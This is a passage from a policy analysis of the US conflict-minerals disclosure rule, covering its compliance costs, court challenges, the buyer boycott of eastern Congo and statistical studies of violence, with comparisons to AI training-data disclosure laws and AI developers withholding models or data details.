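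The survey left out suppliers, most of which had no duty to file anything. A small metalworking shop that sells brackets to a parts maker might receive a questionnaire because a carmaker two steps further along the supply chain has to report. Tulane estimated that a small supplier would need 40 hours of work, a quarter of it by consultants, at a total cost of $3,500. Schwartz and Nelson think Tulane was wrong to assume that suppliers would do as much due diligence as the companies that file. The cost to suppliers is therefore unknown, and it could exceed all the costs the survey counted. A standard industry form now saves suppliers some repetition. GAO found that 93% of the filers that surveyed suppliers in 2023 used it.

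### What the filings revealed

Companies had more than three years between the law's passage and their first reports. In *Challenges for Global Supply Chain Sustainability*, Kim and Davis (2016) analysed the reports filed in 2014 and 2015, about 1,300 a year, and found that almost 80% of companies still could not determine their minerals' country of origin. Only about 1% could certify with confidence that their products were conflict-free. The title of their later article, *80% Of Companies Don't Know If Their Products Contain Conflict Minerals* (2017), is somewhat imprecise, because most of these companies knew that they used tin or gold but not which country it came from.

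According to Journalist's Resource (2016), they also tested whether a company's ability to vouch for its supply chain was related to its organisational complexity, its leverage over suppliers, the intricacy of its supply chain and its public profile. Companies that operated in many countries, and those with large and dispersed supply chains, were less likely to declare their products conflict-free. This matters for a disclosure policy because the companies that buy the most metal tend to have the longest supplier lists. Apple, for example, worked with at least 200 suppliers and 242 smelters and refineries.

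GAO reviewed a sample of the filings every year until its last mandated report, *Conflict Minerals* (2024). The percentages below come from the companies' preliminary inquiries, the second step of the SEC's rule. A company reached a finding if it concluded that its minerals may have come from Congo or its neighbours, did not come from there, or came from scrap.

| Year | Companies filing | Reached a finding | Found that minerals may be from the region |
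|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1,321 | 30% | 4% |
| 2015 | 1,283 | 49% | 29% |
| 2016 | 1,230 | 49% | 25% |
| 2017 | 1,165 | 53% | 32% |
| 2018 | 1,117 | 56% | 38% |
| 2019 | 1,083 | 50% | 35% |
| 2020 | 1,057 | 58% | 42% |
| 2021 | 1,021 | 66% | 41% |
| 2022 | 1,005 | 51% | 35% |
| 2023 | 1,017 | 63% | 47% |

Each percentage has a margin of error of up to 10 points, so year-to-year changes mean little. The rise since 2015 is statistically significant, but it comes entirely from companies saying that their minerals may be from the region. The share that ruled the region out has not grown. A finding of "may be" is weak because a company can reach it without knowing which country the minerals came from, let alone which mine.

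The results of due diligence, the third step, have hardly improved. GAO's *SEC Conflict Minerals Rule* (2016) reports that 67% of the companies that did due diligence in 2015 still could not confirm the source of their minerals. In 2023 the share was 62%.

The reasons appear in GAO's interviews and in the filings. Of the companies that surveyed their suppliers in 2023, 42% did not get answers from all of them. Some suppliers list the smelters for all their products, not just the ones the customer bought. Smelters consider their sources commercially sensitive, so the programmes that audit them may tell customers only whether a source is "high-risk" or "low-risk", or may publish a single list of countries covering all the smelters. According to AppleInsider, even Apple, which has far more leverage than most buyers, wrote in its 2026 filing that it "cannot always determine the countries of origin"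 of the minerals in its parts, because smelters report origins in aggregate.

This is a bad sign for any law that would require downstream AI developers to trace a model's lineage by asking their suppliers. The questions all end up with a few companies in the middle of the chain, and if those companies answer in broad categories, nobody further down can be more specific.

Companies can usually find out which facilities processed their minerals, but a study by Chris Bayer found that almost half of filers did not name them, the trade publication I-Connect007 reports. Most filers complied with most of the legal requirements but scored much lower on a measure of good practice that a human rights organisation helped design.

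The filings are good evidence of effort. In 2023 about 95% of companies reported surveying suppliers, and 79% used data from smelter audits. One reported removing every smelter that did not meet an audit programme's standards, which is what the law's supporters wanted buyers to do. But a company that names a country is usually repeating what a smelter or supplier told it. Of the companies that did due diligence in 2023, only 15% said they could tell whether their minerals had financed armed groups, and all of that 15% said the minerals had not. A reader cannot tell whether these companies had cleaner supply chains or whether companies with bad news chose to report that they did not know. The filings also cannot show what happened at the mines. In a separate analysis, GAO found no reduction in violence in eastern Congo.

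### How the rule weakened

NAM and two other business groups had sued over the rule, and in April 2014 the appeals court struck down the compulsory "conflict free" label but upheld most of the rule. Mining Weekly reported that the SEC asked for a rehearing because another ruling had since made compulsory factual disclosures easier to defend. In August 2015 the same panel reached the same result, two to one. The majority held that the easier test applied only to advertising and labels at the point of sale. It added that the government would have failed that test too, since it had offered only speculation that the label would reduce conflict in Congo.

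After both rulings, companies still had to report facts about their inquiries, but they no longer had to give the plain verdict that a shopper or journalist could have understood at a glance. xAI has also made a compelled-speech argument against AB 2013, but the California statute requires descriptions of datasets and no label like "conflict free", so the minerals rulings probably help xAI only a little.

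The litigation also weakened the audit requirement. Congress had required an independent audit of each company's due diligence report, according to the SEC (2012). The auditor had to assess only whether the company had designed its due diligence in line with a recognised framework and had described it accurately, and did not have to find out where any metal came from. After the 2014 ruling, SEC staff required the audit only for companies that chose to call their products conflict-free.

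That gave companies a reason not to make the claim. In terms of the unravelling theory, it made favourable information costly to disclose. A company that had traced all its metal would have to pay for an audit, at perhaps $25,000 to $100,000 on Tulane's assumptions, while one that reported it could not tell would not need an audit. In 2023 only 7 of 1,017 filers submitted an audit, and none of the 100 companies in GAO's sample called its products conflict-free.

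The SEC staff's 2017 statement on enforcement went further by letting companies stop before due diligence. It does not bind the SEC's commissioners, who could still act, but people in the industry told GAO that some companies took it to mean nobody would penalise them.

About 94% of the companies that filed in 2023 reported doing due diligence, six years after the staff had in effect made it optional. The number of companies filing fell by 14% between 2017 and 2022, but it had already fallen by 12% in the three years before, and mergers explain part of the decline. People in the industry told GAO that companies kept reporting because of market pressure and fear of losing business. Some companies also reported on cobalt, which the rule does not cover. So customers can keep a disclosure practice going when the regulator no longer insists on it, at least once companies have built the systems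 for it. However, GAO's percentages leave out companies that stopped filing, which were probably the least willing to comply.

The rule was still in force in 2026. Reports on the previous year were due on June 1, and the 2017 relief from enforcement still applied, according to Skadden's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026). On June 2, the chairman and vice chairman of the House Financial Services Committee (2026) asked President Trump to end, revise or waive the rule. They cite the estimate that companies have spent $709 million and six million hours on compliance, but don't say that it covers a single year. They also blame the rule for driving American companies out of central Africa. The President does not appear to have acted on the request.

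### The cost argument in AI

Opponents of AI disclosure laws also warn about cost. In 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, opposed AB 412, a California bill that would make developers document the copyrighted works in their training data. EFF argued that start-ups could not afford to identify every work, and that the bill would leave the market to large companies, which can pay for licences and lawyers. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has also argued that the costs of complying with AI laws fall hardest on start-ups. The firm owns stakes in many AI start-ups, so it stands to gain from lighter rules.

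EFF's argument is strong against a duty to list individual works. If an employee costs $50 an hour, the rate in both mineral models, and needs one minute to identify a work and its owner, a collection of 100,000 books would take about 1,700 hours and cost $83,000. A billion web pages would take almost 17 million hours and cost $833 million. Software would have to do nearly all of this work, but that would also be difficult because the US Copyright Office's public catalogue lists titles and owners without the text that a program could match against a dataset.

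The argument is much weaker against AB 2013 and Article 53, which require summaries of datasets. A developer that kept records while collecting its data already has most of what it needs, and some small developers of open models have filled in the EU template. There seems to be no survey of the cost of complying with either law, so claims that it is high or low rest on assumptions, as NAM's and Tulane's did in 2011.

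The mineral figures support the claim that compliance costs small companies more relative to their size. A cost of $190,333 is 0.2% of revenue for a company with $100 million in sales, but almost 1% for one with $20 million. The figures also give a reason to discount forecasts from interested parties, since NAM's lower estimate for filers alone was more than twice the surveyed cost per company, and its total was thirteen times too high.

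But most of the cost of complying with the conflict-minerals rule came from questioning suppliers, which neither AI law requires. An AI developer that has to describe only its own data should therefore need far fewer than 4,600 hours. The rule's costs are a better guide to the cost of a law that made each downstream developer establish its model's full lineage. Such a law would be expensive if thousands of small companies had to write separately to the same few base-model developers, but much less so if each base-model developer had to publish the answers once, in a form that every downstream developer could copy.

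## Trade records and fieldwork on buyers and suppliers who withdrew

A company that cannot trace its minerals can still satisfy a disclosure law if it stops buying from the region it would have to report on. Most smelters that bought tin and tantalum ore from eastern Congo stopped buying it in April 2011, sixteen months before the SEC finished its rule and three years before the first reports were due. AI developers can also withdraw, by keeping a model out of a jurisdiction or publishing less about their data.

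### How buyers left eastern Congo

Congress passed Section 1502 in July 2010. On September 11, Congo's president, Joseph Kabila, suspended all artisanal mining, in which people dig with hand tools, in the provinces of North Kivu, South Kivu and Maniema. His government said it wanted to get armed groups and soldiers out of the mines. It lifted the suspension on March 10, 2011.

Researchers disagree about whether the American law caused the suspension. In *What's Wrong with Dodd-Frank 1502?* (2012), the political scientist Laura Seay argues that Kabila would not have acted without the law, though she also thinks he wanted to look active on security before an election. The Congo Research Group replies that the decree was Kabila's own and that the law did not directly cause the suspension or the boycott that followed. So any estimate of the law's effect that starts in mid-2010 also includes the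 effects of six months of a Congolese policy.

The suspension often strengthened the soldiers it was aimed at. Experts reporting to the United Nations (2011) found that at Rubaya, a tantalum-mining town in North Kivu, soldiers and an unofficial police force made people pay before they could dig. Soldiers also forced miners to work for a colonel at certain hours. Five or six military vehicles carried ore to the city of Goma three times a week.

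The boycott began three weeks after the suspension ended. Two electronics industry groups had set up a programme to certify smelters as conflict-free, and from April 1, 2011, smelters that wanted the certificate stopped buying ore from the region unless it had mineral tags. No tags were available in the Kivus and Maniema. The tin industry's tagging scheme, iTSCi, had chosen two mines there for a trial in June 2010, but the suspension halted the trial.

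Malaysia Smelting Corporation, which according to Seay had bought up to 80% of eastern Congo's tin, announced on April 1 that it would stop buying untagged ore. North Kivu's tin ore sales fell by more than 90% that month, a provincial official said in Metal News' *Congo Tin Sales Tumble 90 Percent as Companies Avoid ‘Conflict Minerals’* (2011). Only three of Goma's 25 exporters were still operating later that year, and they sold mainly to China.

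Section 1502 did not require companies to stop buying from Congo. The UN's due diligence guidelines encouraged them to stay and reduce the risks, but the guidelines' author, Gregory Mthembu-Salter, told the same reporter that companies found it "easier not to buy from Congo than risk damaging their reputations". The SEC's final rule also gave companies a reason to avoid the region, because those that bought from even a peaceful Congolese mine had more to investigate and report.

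### Exports and prices

Before the suspension, officials near Bisie, the largest tin mine in the Kivus, recorded about 10 tons of ore a day on the road out. By August 2011 they recorded 1 ton a day. The price had also roughly halved, so the recorded trade was worth about a twentieth of its earlier value.

Some of the missing trade continued in secret. Between May and August 2011, 947 tons of tin ore arrived in Goma by air and road, but exporters declared only 361 tons. Traders may have been storing some of the other 586 tons, but Congolese mining officials thought most of it had gone to or through Rwanda. A year later, experts for the United Nations (2012) found that official exports of tin, tantalum and tungsten from eastern Congo had nearly stopped, except in northern Katanga, the only area where minerals were tagged. North Kivu recorded no tin ore exports from January to April 2013, though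 it exported 47.4 tons of tantalum ore.

Local prices depended heavily on whether a mine had tags. The per-kilogram prices below come from fieldwork and UN reports compiled in *‘Conflict Minerals’ initiatives in DR Congo* (Matthysen and Zaragoza Montejano, 2013) for the International Peace Information Service (IPIS), a Belgian research institute.

| Place | Ore | 2010 | During the boycott | April 2013 |
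|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mubi, near Bisie (no tags) | Tin | $5.50 | $2 (2012) | No figure |
| Nyabibwe (tags from October 2012) | Tin | Up to $7 | $2.50 at most (early 2012) | $3 to $5 |
| Kisengo, northern Katanga (tags from 2011) | Tantalum | 13,000 francs | 30,600 francs (September 2012) | 40,000 francs |

World tin prices were slightly higher in 2013 than before the suspension, so they do not explain the falls at Mubi and Nyabibwe. At Kisengo the price miners received tripled, but the world price of tantalum nearly tripled too. Tags seem to have let Kisengo's miners benefit from that rise, while miners at Rubaya, who had no tags and few buyers, largely did not.

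Sales resumed first where a company or a government paid for a separate supply chain. The Dutch government helped fund one at Nyabibwe, in South Kivu, where a single trader bought the tagged ore and Malaysia Smelting processed it. The chain had exported more than 200 tonnes by February 2013, and the first 200 tonnes were worth $1.7 million, or $8.50 a kilogram. The number of registered miners rose from no more than 100 to 1,294.

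This arrangement put the miners at a disadvantage because the trader had no competitors. After the smelter found arsenic in the ore, the price of tagged ore fell below the price of untagged ore in March 2013, and many miners left. In northern Katanga, where another company had exclusive rights at four large mines, miners protested against low prices in September 2011, and police and soldiers killed two civilians.

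Tagging then spread through South Kivu and Maniema, according to iTSCi's *UN experts report progress in 3T due diligence* (2013). The share of filers whose minerals may be from the region has risen since 2015, which also suggests that some buyers returned, though their tin could have come from Rwanda.

### What the boycott cost miners

The most quoted estimate of lost work is also the weakest. Seay reports local activists' estimate that 1 million to 2 million people were out of work, and multiplies it by five or six dependants each to reach 5 million to 12 million people affected. She says no survey supports these figures, and her own summary gives a much wider range, from tens of thousands of miners to 2 million. The UN experts wrote of "tens of thousands" who depended on artisanal mining in the affected provinces. Matthysen and Zaragoza Montejano put the number of artisanal miners at hundreds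 of thousands, so 2 million out of work looks too high even if it includes porters and traders.

Seay is more convincing on how the losses spread. In some mining areas people used ore as money and could pay school fees with a teaspoon of tantalum ore. Planes that flew into remote towns to collect minerals had also brought in fuel, salt and candles. When the flights stopped, people could not buy these goods even if they had cash.

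IPIS has better evidence on household incomes. In April and May 2013, its researchers held discussions and interviews in nine places across four provinces. They often questioned miners and miners' wives in separate groups to learn about life beyond the mining site. They also spoke to traders, pit owners, officials and local organisations.

In Nyabibwe, people recalled that shops had closed, thefts of goats and crops had increased, and few trucks had come. A headmaster there had told UN experts that 30% of pupils had dropped out by 2012. Once tagging began, shops reopened and most children returned to school, but incomes were still lower than before the suspension. Pit bosses who used to buy property in the cities could now afford only livestock. Near Bisie, which had no tags, miners were living mainly from farming, and local people said only a third of miners' children were in school.

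In Lubutu, a remote part of Maniema, many miners had moved to gold and diamonds, which reduced the harm to them. But soldiers were still demanding illegal taxes from them.

These interviews are good evidence of what people lived through but weaker evidence of how much the US law contributed to it. People compared 2013 with their memories of 2010, and the researchers chose sites to show a range of conditions, not at random. The suspension and the boycott also came too close together to separate their effects on a family's income. Prices help distinguish the two, because they stayed low for two years after Kabila lifted the suspension, and at Nyabibwe they rose after tagged sales began.

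Several other researchers concluded that the schemes were reaching too few mines. Cuvelier, Vlassenroot and colleagues, who studied several mining communities in *Analyzing the Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Congolese Livelihoods*, noted how slowly the schemes were spreading. In September 2014, 70 academics and other specialists wrote in an open letter that only a small fraction of the hundreds of mining sites had entered a tagging or certification scheme, and that the rest faced illegality or collapse. Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt, in *More Legislation, More Violence?*, cite the letter as part of wider doubts that minerals drive the conflict.

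### Whether the mines improved

The Enough Project, a Washington advocacy group that had campaigned for the law, accepts that it hurt miners. In Marketplace's *The long arms of a U.S. law reach Congo* (2014), its country director compared the law to quinine, bitter but necessary, and argued that people in mines controlled by armed groups had also suffered without the law. The UN experts also supported the law, calling it "a critical catalyst for reform" in answers that the Congo Research Group published. They pointed to higher output and better governance in northern Katanga.

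The Enough Project's main figure, reported in 2014, is that armed groups and soldiers were absent from about two-thirds of the tin, tantalum and tungsten mines that IPIS had surveyed. In 2010, the UN had found that almost all of eastern Congo's most productive mines were under army or rebel control.

The two figures suggest a large improvement, but its size is unclear because they cover different sets of mines. The earlier figure covers the most productive mines, which armed groups had most reason to seize, while the later one also includes small mines. Some of the surveyed mines may never have had soldiers. The researchers Ben Radley and Christoph Vogel wrote in 2014 that armed actors controlled only "a small number" of mines, according to Environmental Peacebuilding's *How Dodd-Frank Is Failing Congo*. A campaigner at Global Witness, another advocacy group, said in the same article that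 the number was hard to establish because it kept changing.

In a paper filed with the SEC, the Enough Project also said that traced minerals sold for 70% more than untraced ones. That is a strong reason to join a tagging scheme, but miners near Bisie had no scheme to join. They got the lower price because of where they worked, even if their mine was peaceful.

Armed groups can lose income because buyers avoid a region or because conditions in the mines improve. Suppose soldiers take a tenth of the ore from a mine that produces $50,000 worth a day. They get $5,000, and everyone else shares $45,000. If buyers leave and the mine's output falls to $2,500 a day, the soldiers get $250 and everyone else shares $2,250. If the soldiers leave instead, they get nothing and everyone else shares $50,000. A measure of conflict financing would show nearly the same success in both cases.

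In 2011 the effect was mostly avoidance. The UN experts concluded that these minerals were financing less conflict because output had fallen and production had partly moved to peaceful areas. UN News' *DR Congo* (2011) reports the same finding and adds that a greater share of the remaining trade had become criminal. iTSCi says most armed groups had turned to gold, where there was little due diligence. Rockmore, Rudstein and colleagues (2026), in *The Dodd-Frank Act’s Persistent Effect on Violence*, attribute part of the later pattern of violence to that shift.

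Improvement is easiest to see in places that outsiders watched closely. In 2013, people in Nyabibwe said the mine had no soldiers and the area was safer, but Enough had reported that army and police officials still received weekly payments from mining cooperatives. At Rubaya, inspectors found 11 of 21 sites free of armed groups, and residents reported better security. Yet Rubaya's minerals had no tags, and its only buyers were two companies that exported to China and Hong Kong. A representative of the miners was glad the two companies had stayed.

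The withdrawal of buyers did not even keep armed men away from Bisie. The army left in 2011, and a rebel group then taxed local people and placed its own collaborators in the trade. Soldiers returned in February 2012, and Global Witness found in 2013 that they still controlled the mine.

### Models withheld from Europe

AI developers have withdrawn from places whose laws they consider risky. In September 2024 Meta released Llama 3.2, a family of models that included some able to interpret images. The licence does not grant rights in the models that interpret images to people who live in the EU or companies based there. Europeans may still use products that developers elsewhere build on them. The licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, has the same exclusion.

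Meta said in July 2024 that it would keep such models out of the EU because the regulatory environment there was unpredictable. The news site Axios reported that the difficulty was whether data protection law allowed Meta to train on Europeans' posts. A month earlier, Meta had paused a plan to do so at the request of Ireland's data-protection regulator.

Disclosure was probably not the reason. Article 53 also requires a training-data summary for text models, and Meta kept offering its text-only Llama models in Europe. If Meta had mainly wanted to avoid the summary, it would have had the same reason to withhold the text-only models too.

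The Chinese company Tencent excluded the EU from the licence for its Hunyuan-Large model in November 2024. A month later, the licence for its video model, HunyuanVideo, also excluded the United Kingdom and South Korea. Tencent gave no reason in either licence, so any motive is an inference. Neither Britain nor South Korea then had a law like Article 53, which suggests that Tencent was concerned about legal risk more broadly.

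An exclusion like Tencent's could still leave another company with a duty to disclose. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, if an upstream developer has clearly excluded the EU market, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it there counts as the model's provider. If the letters company did this, it would have to publish a summary of training data it had never seen, and would probably breach the licence too.

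Miners in Congo lost their income when smelters stopped buying. When Meta withholds a model from Europe, the harm falls instead on European developers, who lose a tool. A European author whose novel is in the training data gains nothing, because the model still exists and people elsewhere can use it.

### Developers who say less about their data

Developers can withdraw documentation more easily than they can withdraw a model. In its February 2023 paper on the first Llama model, Meta listed the training datasets and the share of each. They included Books3, a collection of pirated books. In the Llama 2 paper five months later, Meta said only that the data came from publicly available sources. Authors sued Meta that month and used the first paper's list as evidence. Legal risk is a plausible reason for the change, but Meta did not give a reason in the second paper.

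OpenAI did give reasons for disclosing less. Its 2020 paper on GPT-3 named five datasets and their proportions, but in its March 2023 report on GPT-4, it withheld how it had built the dataset, citing competition and safety. Copyright may also have mattered, but that is again an inference. Both companies reduced disclosure before any law required a training-data summary, so a mandate cannot have been the direct cause.

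The reasons are clearer for some datasets that were taken down entirely. The main host of Books3 removed it in August 2023 after a complaint from a Danish anti-piracy group, though copies kept circulating. In December 2023 the German non-profit LAION withdrew LAION-5B, a list of links to billions of captioned images, after Stanford researchers found that some led to suspected images of child sexual abuse. LAION removed the links that child-protection organisations had identified and published a cleaned version in August 2024. Developers who had already downloaded the original could still use it.

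## Statistical studies of violence and infant deaths near the mines

Congolese miners who lost their buyers had few other ways to earn a living, whereas a developer that loses a dataset can usually train on another. Economists have tried to measure how Section 1502, which Congress passed in 2010, affected violence and infant deaths around the mines. Most found more violence after the law passed, especially in areas with gold. The researchers who found the clearest benefit measured changes from 2014, when companies first had to report, so their baseline already includes the boycott.

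### Difference-in-differences

Violence in eastern Congo rises and falls for many reasons, so comparing the years before and after the law gives only weak evidence of the law's effect. Most of these researchers use a form of difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in places affected by a policy with the change in unaffected places.

Suppose that armed groups looted 10 of 100 villages near covered mines and 6 of 100 villages elsewhere in the year before the law. A few years later, they looted 25 of the villages near the mines and 9 of those elsewhere. The number of looted villages rose by 15 near the mines and by 3 elsewhere, so the method's estimate of the law's effect is the difference, 12 more looted villages.

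This works only if looting near the mines would also have risen by 3 without the law. Nobody can observe that, so researchers check whether the two groups of villages followed similar trends before the law. That check would not detect a rebel offensive that happened to start near the mines just after the law passed.

The estimate also assumes that the law did not affect the comparison villages. If armed men left the covered mines and looted the comparison villages, the law caused some of the 3 extra cases there, and subtracting all 3 understates its effect.

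### Looting and the move to gold

*Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?* (Parker and Vadheim, 2017) starts from the economist Mancur Olson's idea of a "stationary bandit". An armed group that expects to tax the same mine next year has a reason to protect the miners and leave them enough to keep working. The group loses that reason if the mine's ore no longer sells.

They studied eastern Congo from 2004 through 2012, using the locations of 659 artisanal mines and ACLED, a database of conflict events drawn mainly from news reports and aid agencies. They compared territories, each about the size of a US county, and expected the law to have the most effect in those where President Kabila suspended mining or where the US State Department had mapped conflict mines. Stoop and colleagues report that the study found the law made looting of civilians at least 143% more likely and shifted battles towards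 territories with gold.

In their explanation, some armed groups left mines that produced tin, tantalum or tungsten, known as the 3Ts, and looted civilians instead. Others fought over gold mines, and some groups already at gold mines turned to looting to avoid those fights. Section 1502 covers gold too, but gold is far easier to smuggle. A kilogram of gold was worth about $37,000 at 2015 world prices, while a kilogram of tin ore sold for $3 to $5 at Nyabibwe in 2013. Satellite images support part of this account. Forest clearance slowed around 3T mines but not around gold mines, so miners probably did stop digging at many 3T sites rather than keep digging and sell in secret.

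Stoop and colleagues repeated the analysis for the same mines and years with a slightly different statistical model. They found that the monthly chance of looting in a treated territory rose from 3.7% to 8.4%, an increase of 127%. The result was significant at the 5% level, meaning that if the law had no effect, an increase this large would appear less than one time in twenty.

They then used a newer list of 2,282 mines. It added existing mines that surveyors had not reached before, often because of bad roads or danger. With these included, the estimated increase in looting fell to 89%. The original list may have favoured accessible mines, where a change in the official trade matters most.

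Finally, they extended the study to 2015. The table gives their results for all 70 territories of eastern Congo, 27 of them treated.

| Event | Monthly chance before the law | Change, 2004–2012 data | Change, 2004–2015 data | Extra change linked to gold, 2004–2015 data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battles | 12.7% | +42% | +46%, weak evidence | +44% |
| Looting | 3.7% | +89% | Not significant | +51% |
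| Attacks on civilians | 11.9% | +52% | Not significant | +28% |
| Riots | 1.8% | +200% | +233%, weak evidence | Not significant |

The last column contains the study's best-known figures, which are easy to misread. Stoop and colleagues multiplied the extra violence per gold mine by 46.8, the average number of gold mines in a treated territory, so the figures compare a territory that has 46.8 gold mines with one that has none. The fourth column gives the total change in an average treated territory, for which the evidence is weaker. In the quarter of treated territories with the most gold, the gold-related increase was 135% for battles and 138% for looting.

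Violence did not increase with the number of 3T mines. In the data covering a longer period, looting fell by half a percentage point for every ten 3T mines, but this was significant only at the 10% level and only in one version of the model. Miners had also moved from 3T mines to gold mines, so the risk to each person who stayed may not have fallen.

### Congo compared with other countries

If the law spread violence throughout eastern Congo, comparing its territories with each other would miss some of the effect. *Good Intentions Gone Bad?* (Bloem 2023) therefore compares Congo with African countries the law didn't cover, using monthly data from 2004 through 2016. Before the law, an average Congolese territory had a 14% chance of conflict in a given month. According to Bloem's 2019 slides for the paper, the law added 14.3 percentage points, roughly doubling the risk, with a standard error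 (a measure of statistical uncertainty) of 0.7 points.

That small standard error makes the result look more certain than it is, because Congo is only one country and anything that happened there after July 2010 could have caused the increase. Bloem tested this by applying the same calculation to countries the law did not cover. Nine-tenths of the estimates for those countries fell between a decrease of 4.2 points and an increase of 7.9 points, so the increase in Congo was unusually large, but the test does not show whether the law caused it.

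For Congo and its nine neighbours together, Bloem found no evidence of an effect. The estimate was an increase of 0.1 points, with a standard error of 1.6. This is described in the slides as a "precise null", but the 95% range runs from a decrease of 3.0 points to an increase of 3.2. Because the average monthly risk before the law was only 3%, the result is compatible with conflict either doubling or nearly disappearing.

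In *The Unintended Consequences of Regulating ‘Conflict Minerals’ in Africa’s Great Lakes Region*, a post for the World Bank's Development Impact blog, Bloem also reports that employment at targeted mines fell by about half. Armed groups may also have been present at these mines less often, as the law's supporters hoped, but the evidence is weaker. Bloem suggests that lost jobs increased the conflict, because a miner with no income gives up less by joining an armed group. The slides quote a Washington Post story about a boy who joined a militia at 14, after his father could no longer earn enough at a tin mine to pay for school.

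The estimate for jobs compares 3T mines with other mines, including gold mines, so it would overstate the job losses if miners moved from 3T mines to gold mines. Suppose 100 people work at a tin mine and 100 at a gold mine, and 25 move from tin to gold. The tin mine now has 50 fewer workers than the gold mine, although only 25 people changed jobs and nobody became unemployed. Some of the job losses that Bloem measured may have been moves like these.

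### Lost trade and infant deaths

*No Blood in my Mobile* (Moreau-Kastler, 2026) measures the region's lost trade by comparing exports of the 3Ts with exports of other minerals, and covered countries with other producers. Exports of the 3Ts from Congo and its neighbours fell by 76.5%, while other producers exported 22% more. Prices for the 3Ts in the covered countries fell by about 16%, much less than the fall from $5.50 to $2 at Mubi, near Bisie, but the regional figure also includes places where miners could still sell to official buyers.

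About 18% of the lost exports were due to trade that moved through what Moreau-Kastler calls legal havens, countries whose rules make it hard to learn who buys and sells. These countries bought minerals from the region at lower prices and re-exported more of them to places where regulated US companies have metal suppliers. Some of the apparent boycott was therefore rerouted trade, which may have softened the loss for miners but may also have preserved income for armed groups.

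Moreau-Kastler also estimated the cost to regulated US companies by comparing them with others in the same industry. The regulated companies' sales fell by 3%, and the average company's administrative costs rose by about $30,000 a year, far less than the first-year average of $545,962 in Tulane's survey.

Miners' families had less to spend on food and medical care. Parker, Foltz and Elsea (2016), in *Unintended Consequences of Sanctions for Human Rights*, studied deaths among children born before 2013. They found that the law made an infant's death at least 143% more likely in villages near the targeted mines, the same percentage that Parker and Vadheim found for looting. If 60 of every 1,000 infants would otherwise have died, a 143% increase would bring the number to about 146. Parker, Foltz and Elsea also found "suggestive evidence" that the boycott caused these deaths by reducing mothers'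 use of health-care goods and services for their infants.

This is the most serious harm that anyone has attributed to the law. The explanation does not depend on any increase in violence, and it fits what people in Nyabibwe and elsewhere told interviewers about lost income. But the period includes Kabila's suspension and the worst part of the boycott, before tagged sales had resumed in most places. The result is evidence of a large early effect and does not cover children born after 2012.

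### Evidence of benefits

The strongest evidence for the law comes from Baik, Even-Tov and colleagues (2024), in *The Real Effects of Supply Chain Transparency Regulation*. They collected the names of smelters from company reports filed between 2014 and 2018 and found that the share with conflict-free certificates gradually rose. More companies bought from a smelter, directly or through suppliers, once it had a certificate.

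Companies were also more likely to shift towards certified smelters if people downloaded their conflict-minerals reports more often from the SEC's website. Fung and colleagues' action cycle predicts this kind of response. However, a campaign against a company could cause both the downloads and the shift.

Baik and colleagues divided Africa into about 10,000 squares, each 55 kilometres across, and used data from 2010 through 2019. They compared conflict in squares with and without mines, inside and outside the covered countries, before and after reporting began. The average number of conflicts in the covered countries' mining squares fell by about 35% relative to other places. Conflict there also became less likely to rise when mineral prices rose, as one would expect if armed groups were earning less from minerals.

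This test covered large industrial mines, but most 3T mining in the region is artisanal and more exposed to armed groups. Baik and colleagues therefore ran a second test on artisanal mines in eastern Congo. Conflict fell significantly in territories where 3T mining was common, and there was weak evidence that it rose where gold mining was common.

*Can Audits Shift the Battleground?* (Chang and Christensen, 2024) looks more closely at gold mines that received conflict-free certificates. Congolese officials choose which mines to inspect. If inspectors find no sign that a mine finances armed groups, the mine can sell to official exporters at a higher price. Inspectors then return at least once a year.

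The researchers compared these mines with uncertified gold mines in the same territory. In an average year, 27.1% of all gold mines had at least one conflict within 10 kilometres. After a first inspection, the chance of conflict nearby fell by 8.4 percentage points, or almost a third. Three years later it was about 13 points lower. Nearly all of this decline was in violence by armed groups, and riots and protests changed little.

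But conflict became more likely farther away, by 1.9 points at 25 to 50 kilometres from a certified mine and by 5.1 points at 50 to 75 kilometres. Within 75 kilometres as a whole, the likelihood of conflict hardly changed. This measure is crude over such a large area, because a year with one attack counts the same as a year with fifty. But the number of deaths did not fall significantly over the whole area either, so Chang and Christensen are probably right that most of the violence moved.

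Armed groups may also have switched to less visible ways of taking money, since inspectors can see soldiers robbing miners more easily than they can detect a tax collected in a nearby village. Chang and Christensen argue that an armed group therefore has a reason to protect a certified mine at the expense of others in its area and to keep taxing it indirectly. A survey they cite found armed groups at 10% of certified mines and 40% of uncertified ones, which is a real improvement if the survey did not miss hidden taxation.

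### The longest study and the GAO's judgement

Rockmore and colleagues, who work for the US government, use the longest data series, from July 2004 through December 2022. Like Parker and Vadheim, they compare more affected territories in eastern Congo with less affected ones and count the law as starting in July 2010.

They found that violence in a given month became 69% more likely in treated territories with an average number of gold mines, and battles 102% more likely. The gold result for violence was significant at the 1% level and held when they ended the data in 2016, used only mines that surveyors had visited before 2011, or allowed each territory its own trend.

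The results for treated territories overall are less clear. The text says that the law had no significant overall effect on whether violence occurred, but the table shows an increase of 6.1 percentage points with a standard error of 3.5, which is significant only at the 10% level. A separate model of the number of violent events estimates a rate two and a half times as high, significant at the 1% level, yet the text also calls this increase insignificant. The size of the overall effect also changes a lot with the method, so it is safer to rely on the gold result.

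Rockmore and colleagues report no consistent effect for 3T mines. But in one version of their model, which groups territories by number of mines, the coefficients for territories with the fewest and the most 3T mines are negative, meaning less violence than in treated territories without such mines. In the text, however, Rockmore and colleagues describe these results as increases. If the table is correct, the result gives some support to Baik and colleagues' more favourable finding.

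The GAO most recently judged, in its 2024 report, that "peace and security have not improved with the SEC disclosure rule" (quoted in RealClearWorld's *Mineral Trade Did Not Cause Conflict in the Congo*, 2025). Thousands of people died in renewed fighting in early 2025. The GAO's judgement may not be independent of the 2026 study, because Baik and colleagues' acknowledgements list Ryan Vaughan, one of Rockmore's co-authors, as a GAO employee.

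Violence could have stayed high even if the law had cut armed groups' income from minerals. Experts who spoke to Rockmore and colleagues pointed to corruption, ethnic tension, a lack of economic opportunity and rivalry between Congo and its neighbours. Stoop and colleagues cite an estimate that only 8% of conflicts are over natural resources. They also cite UN reports that some armed groups turned to charcoal, cannabis and palm oil for income.

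### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Start date | Data end | 3T areas | Gold areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parker and Vadheim | 2010 | 2012 | Battles moved away | More battles |
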